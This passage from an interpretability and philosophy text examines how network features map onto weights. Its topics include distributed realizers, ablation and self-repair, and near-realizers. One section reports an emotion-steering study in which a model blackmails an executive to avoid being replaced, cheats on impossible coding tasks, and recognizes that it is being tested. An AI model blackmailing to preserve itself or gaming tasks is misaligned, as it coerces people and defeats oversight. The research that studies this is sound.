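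A successful edit does not show that the original computation took place in the edited weights. Raising the bias of M in the match detector from 1 to 3 makes it report a match on (5, 3), although the bias plays no part in comparing the two numbers. Peter Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch in language models in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and then edited the weights of various layers to change those facts. The traced locations were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. The tracing results may still be right, since a fact can depend on one layer while a change in another is enough to override it. But unless we know how the layers work together, we cannot use a successful edit to confirm a location, or use a location to choose an edit.

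An edit tests an explanation better when the explanation predicts the exact result, including on other inputs. In the five-neuron network, the derivation implies that the neurons double the angle t/2. If we turn the phase in every neuron's incoming weights by w/2 (25.7° for p = 7) and keep the outgoing weights fixed, t should increase by w and every answer by 1. Given 3 and 6, the edited network does answer 3 instead of 2, and the bound on the angle error guarantees the same shift for the other 48 pairs.

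## Realizers spread over many components

In the modular addition networks, a whole group of neurons performed the role together, and the derivation explained what each of them contributed. In a language model, a realizer may extend over thousands of neurons or several attention heads, with no such derivation to connect them. Researchers call all of these realizers "distributed", but the word covers three different situations:

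- **Spread:** The realizer involves many neurons or heads, but it is compact in other coordinates, for example as a single direction.
- **Overlapping:** The same neurons or weights also belong to the realizers of other features.
- **Redundant:** Several parts of the network are each enough to produce the effects in the role.

A realizer can fit more than one of these descriptions.

### The equality network in mixed coordinates

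In the small equality network by Geiger and colleagues, h₁ and h₂ register whether the first pair of numbers matches, and h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair. Suppose we build another network that mixes one value from each pair:

u = (h₁ + h₃)/√2  v = (h₁ − h₃)/√2

The other two values, h₂ and h₄, do not change. The values u and v could be two coordinates of a residual stream, but they cannot both be outputs of ReLU neurons, because v is sometimes negative. The mixing loses no information, since h₁ = (u + v)/√2 and h₃ = (u − v)/√2. With suitable weights in the next layer, the new network gives the same output as the old one on every input.

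Suppose a researcher wants to make the new network represent the first pair as different. The base input is (0, 0, 1, 1), where both pairs match, and the source input is (1, 0, 1, 1), where only the first pair differs. The output y should become positive, because one pair now counts as different and the other as matching.

| Values copied from the source | u | v | Implied h₁ | Implied h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
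| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u only | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| v only | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.51 |
| u and v | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

Changing u alone raises h₁ and h₃ equally, so the network treats both pairs as different and wrongly outputs agreement. Changing v alone happens to give the right answer, but it pushes h₃ to −0.5, a value no input can produce. With the base (0, 0, 1, 0) and the source (1, 0, 0, 0), copying v gives the wrong answer. It turns h₁ on but also turns h₃ off, so the network outputs disagreement, although both pairs should count as different.

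To change the first pair's state but not the second's, we have to move u and v by the same amount. Adding 0.71 to both raises h₁ by 1 and leaves h₃ unchanged. Adding 0.71 to u and subtracting it from v raises only h₃.

The mixed network tracks the two pairs separately, as cleanly as the original does, but along directions at 45° to the coordinates. A researcher who studied only u would find that it responds to both pairs and that ablating it disturbs both roles, and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't track the pairs separately. Failing to find a realizer in single neurons is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Networks trained on this task are like the mixed version, which is why Geiger and colleagues needed distributed alignment search to find a suitable rotation.

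We can also find the right directions from the weights, without running the network. In the original network, the neuron g₃ adds h₁ and h₂, and g₄ adds h₃ and h₄. In the mixed network, g₃ has a weight of 0.71 on both u and v, while g₄ has 0.71 on u and −0.71 on v. These two pairs of weights give the directions along which the roles separate.

The two directions are perpendicular, so each role has its own direction. The three features stored as arrows 120° apart in a plane can't be separated this way, so their realizers overlap as well as being spread. The weights that store them are still a sum of three parts, one for each feature, so activations can overlap even when the weights have separate parts.

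### Do shared weights rule out separate beliefs?

An influential argument in the philosophy of mind depends on whether they do. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks, people have no beliefs. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs are functionally discrete. A person can gain or lose one while keeping the others, and one belief can cause an action or inference while another stays idle.
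2. In some networks, each weight helps to store many propositions, and the information about each proposition is scattered across the network.
3. In such a network, therefore, no part is active for one stored proposition and idle for another.
4. So nothing in such a network is a belief.

The first premise rests on how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. We can say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. If Inspector Clouseau has two reasons to infer that the butler is lying, one about a closed hotel and one about a canceled train, we assume there is a fact about which of them led to the inference.

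To support the second premise, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden neurons and one output. It learned to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Every judgment depends on many of the same weights. They then trained another network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and the researchers found no particular difference that corresponded to the added proposition.

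This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn the same propositions. A better test would be to try to remove a single proposition from one network.

The last step also needs an assumption about when a theory's failure shows that the things it describes don't exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were wrong about the planets, which do exist, while chemists once thought that burning things released phlogiston, which doesn't. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates such cases. They think beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, because the states of these networks are so unlike beliefs. They also restrict the argument to networks that serve as theories of the mind, rather than of how the brain implements it, and they take no position on whether such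 theories are true.

Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, rejects the argument's first premise, holding that our everyday talk of beliefs places no substantive constraints on how the mind is built. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offer a model as a counterexample to the step from shared weights to joint activity. They reconstruct this step as the claim that if the neurons and connections that encode one representation are active, then so is every other representation they encode.

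A matrix of four weights is enough to show why this step fails. It is the sum of two rank-one parts, each of which stores one association:

| | First part | Second part | Whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 1 | 2, −2 | 3, −1 |
| Bottom row | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |

Every weight in the whole matrix combines a contribution from each part. On the input (1, 1), the matrix gives (2, 4). All of this comes from the first part, because the second gives 1 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 0 and 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. On the input (1, −1), the result is (4, 2), and the first part contributes nothing. Subtracting the second part changes all four weights but removes only the second association, leaving the first intact. Both associations are spread over all four weights, yet each can be active, inactive or removed independently of the other.

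Each part in this example extends over all four weights and is compact only as a rank-one matrix, just as the first pair's state in the mixed equality network was compact only as a direction. A defender of the argument could object that whatever is discrete in the example isn't really distributed. But if "distributed" has to mean scattered under every possible description, premise 2 is much harder to establish, and looking at individual weights cannot establish it.

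Ramsey and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence alone. They conceded that such a hidden encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but said critics had to show that it was likely, not just possible.

Parameter decomposition now provides some of that evidence. When Vigouroux and Sharkey ablated the subcomponents specific to "import numpy as", the language model lost the completion "np" and little else. This resembles Henry forgetting where the keys are. The ablation shows that a trained network with dense, shared weights can store an association in separately removable parts.

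This doesn't show that the network has beliefs. A belief combines with other beliefs and with desires to produce inferences and actions, and completing a memorized phrase is a much narrower role. It also doesn't show that every network has a separate part for each proposition. The network that judged propositions about animals also answered correctly that cats have legs, although this was not in its training set. It may have learned that what is true of dogs' bodies is usually true of cats' too. In that case, a decomposition might find one part for the general pattern and none for "Cats have legs". So whether a network's stored propositions are functionally discrete is an empirical question about its weights, and the answer may vary from one proposition to another.

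Two other replies locate beliefs in the activations. The first identifies a belief with the pattern of activations that a proposition produces. Ramsey and colleagues object that people keep their beliefs when they are not using them, whereas a network has only one overall pattern of activations at a time. The second reply identifies a belief with the lasting disposition to produce that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that such dispositions last long enough but aren't separate causes, because the same weights underlie all of them. The example above weakens this answer, since two dispositions can depend on the same weights and still be caused by different parts of them.

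### Attention behavior across several heads

Attention heads raise the same problem on a larger scale. Several heads in a layer can together produce one behavior, although researchers usually treat each head as a unit. Bushnaq and colleagues studied this in layer 1 of their decomposed language model. That layer has six heads, and each uses a different slice of the layer's query, key, value and output matrices. A subcomponent belongs to a whole matrix, so it can span all six slices.

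At the end of training, 15 subcomponents of the query matrix and 48 of the key matrix were alive. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the size of each one's weights in each head and found that none was confined to a single head. They regard this as only weak evidence of a shared computation, because a subcomponent's weights in a head may have no important effect there.

To get better evidence, they split the attention score into contributions from pairs, each consisting of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent:

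contribution in a head = q × (U_Q · U_K) × k

Here q is the activation of the query subcomponent at the current position, and k is the activation of the key subcomponent at the earlier position. The two U vectors are the parts of the subcomponents' output directions that fall within the head. Both activations come from the residual stream, which all the heads share, so only the middle factor varies between heads. If q is 2, k is 3, and the middle factor is 0.5 in one head and 0.1 in another, the pair adds 3 to the score in the first head and 0.6 in the second. The model rotates queries and keys by position, so the middle factor also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

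This gives two measures. The *static interaction strength* is the middle factor, adjusted for the lengths of the V vectors and the usual signs of the activations. Apart from those signs, it depends only on the weights. The *data-dependent interaction strength* is the whole product, computed on a particular text. Its sum over all pairs is the attention score.

Bushnaq and colleagues first applied these measures to attention to the previous token, a behavior found in many language models. Head 1 in the layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so it would normally count as the "previous-token head", but several other heads also attend to that token. The obvious candidates for a shared mechanism were the largest query subcomponent and the largest key subcomponent, which were causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Their static interaction was strong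 at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, both in head 1 and in other heads.

Ablations gave strong evidence that one pair of subcomponents produces the attention to recent tokens in all the heads that attend strongly to them. Removing the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention in every one of these heads, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on it. When the researchers subtracted only the pair's contribution from the attention scores, the attention to recent tokens disappeared across these heads.

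The heads could still be redundant copies that all move the same information. To check, the researchers compared which directions of the residual stream the heads take information from and which they write to, weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Among the five heads that seemed to take part, the overlap was mostly close to that of random matrices. This weakly suggests that the heads use one rule for where to attend but carry different information from there. The mechanism for choosing the position is thus spread over the heads.

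The same query subcomponent also belongs to another mechanism. Together with a different key subcomponent, which is important on 16% of tokens, it directs attention to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This interaction is strongest at longer distances, but the range varies by head. Head 4 can attend to such tokens from far away, while heads 0 and 5 attend to those a few tokens back. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this helps the model close brackets or detect whether a token is inside a quotation, but they did not trace how later layers use the information.

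Head 1 therefore resembles the coordinate u in the mixed equality network. Ablating it would remove only part of the previous-token behavior and would also disturb the head's attention to punctuation. Both behaviors depend on the same query subcomponent. Their realizers differ in the key subcomponent, so a researcher has to specify the query-key pair. Even this pair covers only part of a role, because its known effects are limited to where the heads attend.

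### Redundancy and self-repair

When several parts of a network can each produce an effect, ablating one of them may change nothing. We can see this by adding a neuron D to the match detector, with the same incoming weights as A and the same outgoing weight of −1:

M = ReLU(1 − A − D − B)

On the input (5, 3), A and D are both 2, so M is 0 and the network correctly reports no match. If we ablate either A or D, M is ReLU(1 − 2), which is still 0. But if we ablate both, M becomes 1 and the network reports a match.

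Ablating one neuron at a time does not distinguish A and D from the idle neuron A′, whose outgoing weight is zero. The gradients on this input are also the same for all three, because M is switched off. The outgoing weights do distinguish A and D from A′, but in a deep network it is rarely this easy to see what a weight would do if other parts failed.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that language models can compensate for ablations. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top token. The *total effect* is how much that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct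 effect, although it should usually be at least as large because later layers also lose the information they would have received.

The later layers had changed their contributions. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added more to the top token's score. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

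Ablating a component can also cause a smaller loss than expected because a later component was partly cancelling its effect, even if no backup takes over. Suppose one component adds 3 to a token's score and a later one subtracts half of whatever the first adds, for a net rise of 1.5. Ablating the first component lowers the score by only 1.5, although its direct effect was 3, because the later component no longer has anything to subtract. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from such counterweights, which are already active in the intact model. A counterweight belongs to the total realizer, since it affects how strongly a state influences the output, but it is not a second realizer of the role.

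*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes ten attention heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier text. As these heads were removed one by one, backup heads contributed more, and other heads that normally suppress copied tokens nearly stopped suppressing them.

Joint ablations can distinguish backups from counterweights. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads do much of the copying of the name to the output. The right name's score exceeded the wrong one's by 2.57 in the intact model, and ablating all three heads changed this margin by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight backup heads identified in earlier research did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

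Gong and colleagues propose ablating each remaining head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and ranking heads by how much their effect grows. In the enlarged match detector, D's effect for the input (5, 3) grows from 0 to 1 when A is removed, while the effect of A′ stays at 0. A counterweight's effect would shrink, since it would have less to subtract.

This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. Adding the highest-ranked heads to the circuit roughly halved a measure of its incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24.

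### What joint ablations show

The sum of the individual effects is a useful standard because different arrangements of two parts depart from it in different directions. Suppose the intact output is 1 and falls to 0 when both parts are gone:

| Arrangement | Loss without the first | Loss without the second | Loss without both | Compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | larger |
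| Each part supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | equal |
| Both parts are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | half |

The backup heads in GPT-2 small resemble the first arrangement, but results for Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of gene activity in single cells, show the opposite. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and measured the effects on later entries. For pairs of entries related to the same biological process, the joint effect was typically 0.74 times the sum of the separate effects. Kendiukhov also tested all seven combinations for each of eight groups of three, in 200 cells each. The ratio fell to 0.59 for groups from a single process, and ablating the third entry usually added almost nothing once the other two were gone. Of 5,000 effects on later entries,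 94.1% were smaller than the sum and only seven were larger.

Ratios below 1 in the table mean that ablating one entry already does part of the damage that ablating the next would do. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and that each entry carries a copy of much the same information. The table suggests otherwise, because if each entry were a sufficient copy, ablating one would do little and ablating all of them would do much more than the sum of their separate effects. The ratios could be below 1 because the entries' directions overlap, because a later state needs several entries at once, or because the effects level off as the damage grows. Kendiukhov also takes the rarity of larger-than-sum effects as a sign that the model has no logical operations that require several entries together. But when two parts are both necessary, their joint effect is smaller than the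 sum, so this result doesn't exclude such operations. The experiment is good evidence that the entries' effects are not independent, but little evidence that the entries serve as backups for each other.

### The cost of testing combinations

A researcher would have to test every combination of parts to be sure of finding every backup. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of any size. In Geneformer, ablating each of 4,065 dictionary entries once, on just 20 cells, took 17.7 hours. At that rate, testing every pair of entries would take about four years, and testing every group of three would take more than 5,000 years.

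Gong and colleagues avoid most of this computation by choosing in advance which part to remove. For GPT-2 small, their method takes 284 evaluations: two for each of the 141 remaining heads and two for reference. The growth in a head's effect includes its interactions with any one, any two or all three of the missing heads, so these don't need to be tested separately. But the researcher has to know the main heads already, and the method doesn't reveal backups that become active only when some other part is missing.

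Parameter decomposition doesn't require a known starting point, because its standard covers every combination of unimportant subcomponents. But searching for damaging combinations takes a lot of computation, because every step requires running the model and computing gradients. The search also misses some of them, as the longer adversarial searches on the decomposed language model showed.

On the enlarged match detector, this standard would prevent the mistake that single ablations can lead to. If a decomposition marked both A and D as unimportant on (5, 3), some ablation would remove both and the network would report a match, so at least one of them has to count as important. One is enough, because M is 0 as long as A stays in place, whatever happens to D. The importance loss would therefore tend to keep only one of the two neurons. A researcher could find the other by ablating the first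 and running the search again.

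## Roles without sharp boundaries

The difficulties so far have concerned the realizer, which may be spread over many parts or have backups, but the role can also cause trouble. For many features that people want to explain, such as desperation, nobody can say exactly where the causes begin or the effects end. One could object that such features can't be reduced, because reduction identifies a feature with whatever occupies its role, and a role without a definite boundary seems to have no definite occupant. The answer depends on why the role is fuzzy, and there are at least four possible reasons.

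### Four sources of fuzziness

- **A vague concept.** For any two numbers, the output M of the match detector is 1 minus their difference, or 0 if they differ by more than 1. Suppose a researcher says that M registers whether the numbers are "close". The weights are exact, but nothing settles whether 4 and 4.6 are close.
- **A function that changes with context.** In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one query subcomponent directs attention to the previous token when it combines with one key subcomponent, and to punctuation when it combines with another.
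- **An approximate fit.** In the modular addition network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the neurons' combined output differed from the ideal by 3% to 5%.
- **An underdescribed role.** Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a dictionary entry that is active on sentences about business and competition. A role that mentioned only these causes would leave out that the entry promotes the word "war".

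To tell these apart, a researcher can collect inputs on which the state and the role seem to disagree, and ask three questions:

1. Do informed people agree on whether the feature is present? If they know everything relevant about the input and still disagree, the concept is vague.
2. If they agree, does some short condition pick out the mismatches, on new inputs as well as old ones? If not, the state fits the role only approximately.
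3. If such a condition exists, does the state have the same effects when the condition holds as when it doesn't? If so, the role was underdescribed, and adding the condition repairs it. If the effects differ, the state's function changes with context, and it needs a role for each context.

Any answer to question 2 is provisional, because someone may later find a condition that others missed. A state can be fuzzy in several of these ways at once.

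### Lewis on near-realizers

According to Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), a new scientific term names whatever occupies the role its theory describes. Taken strictly, this means that the term names nothing if any clause of its theory is false. That is the right result for "phlogiston", because nothing comes close to fitting phlogiston theory, but it is too harsh for a theory with one small mistake.

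In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) describes a detective who explains a murder by the actions of three people, X, Y and Z. Suppose the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, except that Peacock went to the attic at 11:37 and the detective said Y went at 11:17. "Y" still names Peacock, despite the error. In general, a theory's terms name whatever comes nearest to satisfying the theory, provided it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. If two candidates tie, the term names nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons.

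Lewis admitted that near-realization is hard to analyze. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* suggests a way around this, which is to replace the theory with a slightly weaker one that the near-realizers satisfy exactly. A simple way to weaken a role is to require most of its clauses instead of all of them. Imagine a model of Python code, and this role for the feature "inside a double-quoted string":

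1. An opening double quotation mark activates the state.
2. The closing mark switches it off.
3. Single quotation marks do not affect it.
4. Activating it makes a closing double quotation mark more likely.
5. All this holds for strings of up to 500 tokens.

Suppose candidate P satisfies every clause except 5, because it fades after 100 tokens, and candidate Q satisfies every clause except 3, because single quotation marks also activate it. Neither candidate occupies the role if it requires all five clauses, but both do if it requires any four. By Lewis's standard, the feature's name names nothing in either case. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* explains that, in general, a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things but more likely to fit none.

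Deciding which clauses matter most is a better way to break the tie than counting them. P is the better candidate if the feature is supposed to distinguish two kinds of string, and Q is better if it is supposed to explain how the model handles long strings. The number of clauses a candidate fails depends on how we write the role. If we split clause 3 into one clause about single quotation marks and another about apostrophes, Q fails two clauses out of six, and P wins although nothing in the network has changed.

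Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, describes the underlying puzzle that nothing seems to determine which assumptions belong to a theoretical term's definition. When the term refers to a feature of a network, the researcher has to choose these assumptions, and should do so before testing any candidates. Otherwise they could always drop the one assumption their favorite candidate doesn't satisfy. If candidates P and Q are still tied after the definition is fixed, the role has two realizers, which is a separate problem.

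### Measuring an approximate fit

In exact causal abstraction, a simple model S and a network N have to agree under every intervention that the researcher can translate from one to the other. As Geiger and colleagues note, the theory also has an approximate version, which allows some disagreement. One natural measure is

error = average over interventions i of d(τ(Run(N with i)), Run(S with ω(i)))

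where d is 0 if the two states are the same and grows as they differ more. If d is 1 when the outputs differ and 0 otherwise, the error is 1 minus the interchange-intervention accuracy.

A low average error can hide a serious failure. In the earlier network that computes whether both of its inputs are true, interchanging the neuron H₁ gave the wrong answer for one of the 16 pairs of inputs. The average error is about 6%, but the largest error is 100%, as bad as for a state unrelated to the role. The average also depends on how often each pair is tested, and would be 50% if half the tests used the pair that fails. Anyone who claims that a state fits a role to 94% therefore has to specify the inputs and interventions used.

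Even when the error is small, it may be unclear whether the network has made a mistake or the researcher has described the network wrongly. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that almost matches the circuit for comparing two pairs of objects. On one input, it treats two different objects as the same and gives the wrong answer. One natural description is that some internal state misrepresents the two objects, which would satisfy Harding's third condition for representation. We could also write a model with the same exception built in, which would match the network perfectly and imply that there was no mistake.

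They suggest two possible reasons to prefer the less accurate model. It may be simpler, and therefore better at predicting what the network will do on other inputs. Or the larger system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it.

Simplicity doesn't always favor the intended description, however. The algebra given earlier shows that the small equality network reports disagreement exactly when the larger of the two pairs' differences is more than 199 times the smaller. This rule is short and matches the network's output on every input. The description "reports whether exactly one pair matches" is more familiar, but it is wrong for (200, 0, 1, 0). We call the output on that input an error because the network was supposed to compare pairs, not because of anything in its weights. A functional reduction can use either description if the researcher says which. The same algebra explains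 why the network follows the exact rule and why it departs from the intended one when the ratio exceeds 199.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Emotions are a harder case because the everyday concepts are vague. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied them in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. They specified the causes with examples instead of definitions. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" and "calm", the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences the emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over these stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. This gave them one direction for each emotion.

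To test what activates the directions, the researchers used prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, a user says they feel great because they just took Tylenol and their pain is gone. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and changed nothing else, the direction for "terrified" became more active in the later layers. The direction therefore responds to what the situation means and not just to emotional words.

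To test the effects, they steered the model by adding or subtracting these directions:

| Behavior | Steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences among 64 activities | Toward "blissful" | Average rating rises by 212 points |
| | Toward "hostile" | Average rating falls by 303 points |
| Blackmail in one scenario | None | 22% of runs |
| | Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| | Away from "calm" | 66% |
| | Away from "desperate", or toward "calm" | 0% |
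| Cheating on seven impossible programming tasks | Strongly away from "desperate" | about 5% |
| | Strongly toward "desperate" | about 70% |

The ratings are Elo scores, which come from chess. On the usual scale, a gain of 212 points raises a side's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 77%. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a direction's activation and the model's preferences predicted well how steering would change those preferences (r = 0.85). In the blackmail scenario, an AI assistant learns that a new system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model for the blackmail tests because the final version too often recognized that it was being tested.

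The directions track the present speaker's emotion, which is the user's in the user's messages and the assistant's in its replies. Their function seems to change with context only when this role is underdescribed. Sofroniew and colleagues varied the two speakers' emotions independently and found that the model used nearly the same direction for whoever was speaking and a nearly perpendicular one for the other speaker. The pattern remained when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

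The fit is also approximate. A person's desperation usually lasts for a while, but these directions are active only where the emotion matters for the text at hand. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate classifier to detect a lasting state. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the passages from ordinary documents that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. If the role of desperation includes lasting for some time, the direction does not meet that condition and is at best a near-realizer. The researchers call the resulting patterns of behavior "functional emotions" and stress that these do not imply any subjective experience.

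Experiments cannot remove all vagueness about a role. During a long programming session, the direction for "desperate" became active when the model generated text about having already used 501,000 tokens and needing to be efficient. Informed people could disagree about whether this situation warrants desperation, and more facts about the activations would not settle the disagreement.

The effects are vague too. Steering toward "angry" raised the rate of blackmail at low strengths but lowered it at higher ones, where the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. This seems to fit anger, but a steady rise in blackmail would have seemed to fit it as well, so the role is too loose for either result to be much of a test.

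Emotions are also hard to separate from one another, because similar emotions have similar directions. The direction for "calm" lowers the score of the token "desperate", so the experiments with "calm" and "desperate" are partly the same test. Steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect of steering on blackmail cannot depend only on how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is.

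A sharper concept of desperation would not complete the reduction. The directions are candidates for core realizers, but the experiments do not identify the weights that connect them to blackmail or cheating. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that many other representations contribute to these behaviors.

### The copula-verb detector

For emotions, the researchers started with a concept and looked for a state to match it. Bushnaq and colleagues instead started with the weights of a query subcomponent in layer 1 of their decomposed model and needed a concept to match them.

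The subcomponent is strongly active on most *copula verbs*, such as "is", "seems" and "becomes", which link a subject to a description. But it is causally important on only some of them, mostly after "it", "there" or "here", and usually not after "she", "he" or "they". This pattern roughly matches two constructions that linguists call expletive "it", which refers to nothing (as in "It is unusual"), and existential "there" (as in "There is a problem"). One might conclude that the subcomponent detects these constructions.

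The key subcomponents it interacts with show that this is not quite right. One is active on every "it", including the one in "It is mine", which does refer to something. Another is most active on "there" but also responds to "here" and "it", so the two overlap. The researchers also found that the interaction with the "it" key often makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

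This odd range follows from the weights. Like any query-key pair in this layer, the two subcomponents add to the attention score the product of their activations and a factor set by the weights and the distance between the two tokens. The product is large whenever a copula verb follows an "it" at a suitable distance, even if "it" is not the verb's subject, because none of the three factors depends much on that relation. The query subcomponent can also be very active on "she is" and still be unimportant, because the product is small without a matching key.

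The role "a copula verb with an 'it' somewhere before it" is clear enough to test, though it matches no grammatical category. If we took the role to be detecting expletive "it", the interaction would make many mistakes. Unlike the equality network, this model had no designer who intended either role. Training rewarded it only for predicting the next token. The researchers did not trace how later layers use the detector's output. They suspect a better model would have a better detector, but they do not know whether this one is crude because the model is small or because layer 1 comes so early.

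### How many weights have a short description?

These examples are hand-picked. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* estimates how common short roles are by testing a large sample of single weights. It ablates each weight, finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and shows those places to a language model, which writes 100 short Python functions meant to predict where the weight matters. For one weight in a model of Python code, the best function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

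The method scores a function that predicts where a weight matters by ablating the weight at all other positions. Suppose ablating the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units, and this partial ablation raises it by only 2. The function then accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. The reverse test ablates the weight only at the positions the function selects, which should raise the loss by a large amount, such as 8 of the 10 units. A weight passes if both figures are at least 75% and the function selects no more than half of all positions.

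The paper's summary says that 12 to 31% of the weights in the sparse models have a single short description of this kind. The share depends on how strict the test is:

| Model | Pass on one new sample of text | Pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
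| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The second test reduces the dense models' rates to almost zero, so most of their apparent successes were due to chance. Lasting differences between weights account for 85% to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m.

A weight that fails may still have a sharp role, because the functions examine only the tokens themselves, mostly the current one and its neighbors, and cannot express conditions such as "refers to a person". Pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points with the choice of language model, and stronger models found more descriptions that worked. Some failures therefore come from poor descriptions, and the true share of weights with short roles is probably higher. But a description that passes covers only part of a role, since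 it specifies when the weight matters and not what it does.

A single weight can also have a narrower description than its neuron. One neuron in the Python model is active on numbers. Each of its nine nonzero incoming weights has its own description, and several of these descriptions concern numbers with one, two or three digits. A neuron in the story model responds to speech verbs such as "shouted". Some of its weights raise its activation for these verbs, and others lower it for verbs about thinking. The label "detects numbers" is still accurate for the number neuron, because its outgoing weights are the same whichever incoming weight activated it. The narrower descriptions belong to the third step of the reduction, since they explain how the neuron detects numbers.

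### Feature splitting

How finely a sparse dictionary divides features can depend on its size, which the researcher chooses. When researchers make a dictionary larger, several narrower entries often replace a broad one, which is called *feature splitting*. An entry for numbers might become separate entries for years, prices and page numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a transcoder could become a lookup table with a separate unit for every example in its training data.

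Parameter decomposition discourages splitting for the same reason that it rules out lookup tables. Suppose a network passes two numbers on unchanged. Two subcomponents at right angles are enough to describe this. To use fewer at a time, a decomposition could instead have six subcomponents, along lines 30° apart, and mark only one as important on each input. If the input lies on one of the lines, the subcomponent for that line reproduces it perfectly. But an ablation may leave a neighboring subcomponent on, and the output is then 1.8 times as long as it should be and points 14° in the wrong direction. Training penalizes this error and so discourages such splitting, which helps to explain why extra subcomponents mostly went unused.

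The researcher's choices can still affect the grain of a decomposition, as when the targeted version merges mechanisms that the chosen inputs never separate.

A broad entry and a narrow one can both be accurate, just as the same animal can be both a bird and a robin. The role's effects help to decide which entry to use. If later layers treat years and prices alike, separating them describes a difference in the inputs but not in how the network uses them. If later layers treat them differently, a single role for numbers omits that difference. A researcher can check this by swapping the states for years and prices and seeing whether the output changes.

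### Can a fuzzy role be reduced?

The match detector shows that something definite can occupy a role that has no sharp boundary, contrary to what the objection at the start assumed. Two numbers don't stop being close at any exact point, but M has an exact value for every pair, which rises as the numbers get closer. For 4 and 4.6, M is 0.4, which we can explain from the weights. If we accept that closeness comes in degrees, a state that comes in degrees can realize it, and the explanation covers borderline cases as well as clear ones.

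This reply works only if the state varies in step with the concept. If M jumped from 1 to 0 at a difference of 0.5, we would have to sharpen the role, for example by stipulating that "close" means "within 0.5". But sharpening a role can change which concept we are studying. If a researcher defined desperation as whatever activates a certain direction, the model would have desperation by definition, and the finding that it leads to blackmail might have nothing to do with desperation in the ordinary sense. A sharpened role should therefore agree with the everyday concept at least on the clear cases.

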